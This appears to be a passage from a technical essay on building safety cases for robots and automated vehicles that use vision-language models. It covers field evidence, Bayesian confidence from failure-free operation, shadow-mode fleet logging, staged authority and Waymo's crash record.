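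The third condition favours simple safety functions. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point out that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it monitors. A checker that catches 99 of every 100 dangerous proposals from one model may catch far fewer from another that makes different mistakes. A scanner with a fixed zone is less affected because engineers can calculate the zone for the worst thing the robot could do.

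Avride gives a vision-language model a limited role in its pavement delivery robots. In *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), the company's head of autonomous delivery describes hundreds of robots that drive themselves using onboard sensors and neural networks. Every few seconds, each robot sends a snapshot to the vision-language model, which runs in the cloud. A detailed prompt lists the situations to look for, such as an active crime scene or wet cement that looks like ordinary pavement. If the model flags one, a remote assistant checks the live video. Avride doesn't let the model steer because delays and lost connections would compromise safety.

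This arrangement lets Avride test new models continually and change providers, which would invalidate a proven-in-use claim. It is only a partial example of the design, though, because Nefedov doesn't mention a conventionally developed safety function beneath the neural networks. Avride also plans to move the model onto the robot eventually so that the robot can make more decisions itself. If those decisions could hurt somebody, the question of safety credit would arise again.

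In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose giving such an observer slightly more power. They use NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which checks the road once or twice a second and can hand control to a fail-safe system. One compressed version performed competitively on still images but detected only 10.6% of the anomalies in video. An observer this poor is no worse than none, provided nobody has relaxed the requirements on the rest of the system because of it.

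### Hazards from components rated as not safety-related

ISO 26262 gives the label QM, for "quality management", to components that need no ASIL. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues object in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that developers often take this label to mean a component can't cause a hazard.

Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel only on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something. They rated the possible injuries as severe, the situation as improbable and the event as normally controllable by the driver. Under ISO 26262, this combination gives QM. ISO 21448, the standard on inadequate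 performance, still requires an assessment of the remaining risk. They assumed this risk would be too high and added a requirement that several kinds of sensing confirm which road the car is on.

The objection is sound, and it also applies to robots. The car's component got its low rating partly because the driver was responsible for checking the road, but the car's offer encourages the driver to trust it. Avride's remote staff could come to trust the model in the same way if they looked at a robot only when the model alerted them.

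The delivery robot's scanner prevents collisions, but it won't stop the model from parking the robot across a fire exit. The robot maker therefore has to work out what harm the model's worst possible answer could do even when the scanner works perfectly. Sometimes the maker can remove the remaining hazard by restricting the job, for example by never letting the robot carry knives or hot pans. If the job requires carrying them, the safety argument has to cover the model as well.

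### Field reports as evidence in a safety case

Operating experience can still contribute to a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists operational and field data as one of seven families of evidence, along with expert judgement and formal methods. According to Bishop and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator also divides evidence, into two "legs". One shows excellent production, and the other consists of independent measures that build confidence, including statistical testing. Evidence in one leg doesn't make up for a gap in the other.

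A field record is useful evidence to the extent that it distinguishes a good model from a bad one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend comparing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. One measure they describe divides the difference between these two probabilities by their sum, so a result near 1 means strong support and one near 0 means hardly any.

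Suppose a chatbot provider has received no complaints about overlooked hands. If the model is good at finding hands, the chance of no complaints might be 99%. If it is bad at finding them, the chance might still be 98%, since users rarely notice or care. The measure is 0.01/1.97, or about 0.005. Now suppose engineers stage 300 pictures of gloved hands and the model finds every hand. A model that misses one hand in 10,000 would do this 97% of the time, but a model that misses one in 100 would do it only 5% of the time. The measure rises to 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements to exact numbers here, but these two cases differ enough for a rough judgement to distinguish them.

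Engineers can learn more from a complaint than from the absence of complaints. If ten users report that a model overlooked hands in oven gloves, engineers know that this type of failure exists, no matter how many other users reported nothing. They can then stage the 300 pictures to test for it. The chatbot record helps them choose the test, and the test result goes into the safety case.

Robot fleets can supply such leads too. Avride first used its cloud model to pick rare scenes out of live video and save them for labelling and training, because storing all the video from hundreds of robots would cost too much. A robot maker could use some of these scenes as tests instead, but would have to keep those out of the training data.

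### Combining prior confidence with failure-free operation

Engineers usually know something about a system before it starts work, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with operating experience. The engineer states a prior probability for each possible failure rate and updates it as results arrive. In practice, nobody can justify a complete set of these probabilities for a new robot, but conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements about the failure rate. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give.

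Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to automated cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure probability per mile is no higher than an ambitious target ε. The engineer wants to show that it is below a less ambitious bound p. After n miles without a failure, the guaranteed confidence is very close to

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

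In the example, p is the death rate of human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundredth of that. The classical calculation, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. An engineer who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the target needs only 69 million, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

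The large difference comes from the odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so road miles only have to improve the odds about twofold to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. Starting from 10%, they have to improve the odds 171-fold. Good evidence from before the road trials, such as verification of simple safety subsystems, therefore reduces the number of miles needed. However, no number of clean miles can support a bound below ε.

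Drawing the prior confidence from chatbot use would require a much harder transfer than the one Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) examine in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, where the same car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. They give the old evidence partial credit, whereas the usual choice is to count all of it or discard it. In their example, adverse conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones. If 200 summer scenarios are already complete, the thousand winter ones raise the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and the benefit levels off.

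Moving a model from a chatbot to a robot is a change for the worse in most respects, so an assessor would have little reason to be 90% confident that the robot's job is no harder. The formula from Zhao and colleagues for a change of setting uses no prior knowledge of the new setting except how it compares with the old one. If the assessor is 90% confident that the model met its target as a chatbot, but at most 10% confident that the robot's job is no harder, the guaranteed confidence for the robot is zero, however long the chatbot's record is.

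### A thousand robots for a year

A robot maker can collect better evidence by running the model where it will be used. The maker freezes one version and installs it in robots that are safe without it because the scanner handles the stops. The model answers its one fixed question about each picture, and the robot records the answer but does not act on it.

A thousand delivery robots, each running 20 hours a day, accumulate 7.3 million hours in a year. If the log shows no dangerous failure, the 3/T rule bounds the failure rate at about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence. This meets the SIL 2 limit. Meeting the SIL 3 limit would take just over four years without a dangerous failure. Under the tenfold stricter figures in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the same year of operation supports only SIL 1.

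The log must include the same version and configuration details that a chatbot provider would have to record, and Salako and Muhammad also describe noting the operating conditions at each decision. A rule fixed in advance then determines the right answer. The log must also separate needless alarms from missed hazards, because Salako and Muhammad show that records which only count errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

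The model's answers are easier to judge when it runs without control over the robot. If the model could stop the robot, a safe outcome wouldn't show whether the stop had been necessary. When its output has no effect on the robot, the next few seconds of video usually show whether the answer was right. If the scanner stops the robot, however, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened, often by simulation.

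The scanner can make the reviewing manageable. At ten encounters an hour, the fleet meets people 73 million times a year, and checking every encounter would take 1.2 million hours at a minute each. But the scanner can mark each time something moving comes within two metres, and reviewers can concentrate on cases where the model reported nobody. If that happens once in 1,000 encounters, they have 73,000 clips to watch, which takes about 1,200 hours. They should also check a random sample of the rest, in case the scanner and the model both missed somebody.

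A year without failures is unlikely with current models. SIL 1 would allow the whole fleet about 73 dangerous failures a year, while a model that missed one encounter in 1,000 would have 73,000. The robot maker would still learn the real failure rate and which situations cause failures, without anyone getting hurt.

An update during the year splits the operating record, because hours count only for the version that accumulated them. The table assumes no dangerous failures and evenly spaced updates, and uses the upper limit of each SIL.

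| Updates | Hours per version | Bound on failures per hour | Highest SIL supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 million | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| One, after six months | 3.65 million | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Monthly | 608,000 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Weekly | 140,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | None |

Carrying hours over from the old version requires strong confidence that the new one is no worse. In the car example from Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter about learned components. It describes reusing data from earlier versions as probably infeasible, because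 nobody can explain well enough what a model has learned. That seems right for a retrained vision-language model.

The robot maker must also control when the model is updated. Lee and colleagues warn that a model run by another company may change without notice, so the maker needs its own copy. The maker can then run a new version silently alongside the old one. The fleet adds 20,000 hours a day, so a version without failures would reach the SIL 1 figure after 15 days and the SIL 2 figure after 150.

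### Giving the model authority in stages

After a year of good results in silent operation, the robot maker could let the model trigger extra stops while the scanner still triggers the required ones. Removing the scanner would be a much bigger step, because anyone the model then missed could be injured.

Bishop and colleagues offer a way to decide how fast such a step should go. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation that an engineer can expect to be free of mishaps at a chosen confidence. If the engineer is 92% confident beforehand that the system has no dangerous design faults, any period without mishaps supports 95% confidence in another period five times as long. A fleet of fixed size that has run for two months without a mishap can therefore run for ten more. If the fleet grows at a steady rate from the start, the horizon shrinks to about one and a half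 times the period already completed, because more vehicles accumulate operating time faster.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar argument about airliners. Certification can't show that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole life, but it might justify confidence in the small fleet that flies in the first six months. That fleet's experience would then support confidence in the next six months.

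A vision-language model doesn't fit the assumption about faults. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Bishop and colleagues write that the software of automated cars doesn't fit it either. For these cars, they assume only a low accident rate and use the calculation as an approximation for early trials. In their example, one test car runs for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. Those 13 car-months then support another 39 car-months, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

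That example accepts a 10% chance of a mishap in each period, which may be reasonable for test cars with trained staff on board. It is harder to defend in a hospital corridor, where patients haven't agreed to take part in a trial.

### Waymo's fleet record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the best-known fleet record for a vehicle that relies on learned components. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Across five metropolitan areas, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury-causing crashes, regardless of fault.

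Even so, Waymo calls these data a retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its system is ready. That is sensible, because Waymo had to decide to drive these miles before it had the data from them. Even if nobody had died, the total would fall just short of the 275 million miles required by the classical calculation, and Waymo has updated its software many times over those miles.

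An outside assessment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, was favourable but narrower. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rates at 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, with a sample of about 50 million Waymo miles. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer "on a limited scale", and the institute wants better federal monitoring. In its study, *Rise of the machines*, the institute limits the findings to the vehicles it examined and warns that its method of coding crash reports can't keep up with growing fleets.

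A good average doesn't settle every safety question, because a systematic failure can repeatedly injure people in one kind of situation while the overall injury rate stays well below the human rate. CBT News, which covers the car trade, notes that Waymo has had a string of recent recalls and faced federal scrutiny over specific incidents.

Waymo's figures also cover whole cars, including their sensors and safeguards, so they don't give a failure rate for any one network. A maker of delivery robots could build a similar record for whole robots, but would have trouble finding a baseline, because hardly anybody records how often porters bump into people with trolleys the way police and insurers record crashes by human drivers.
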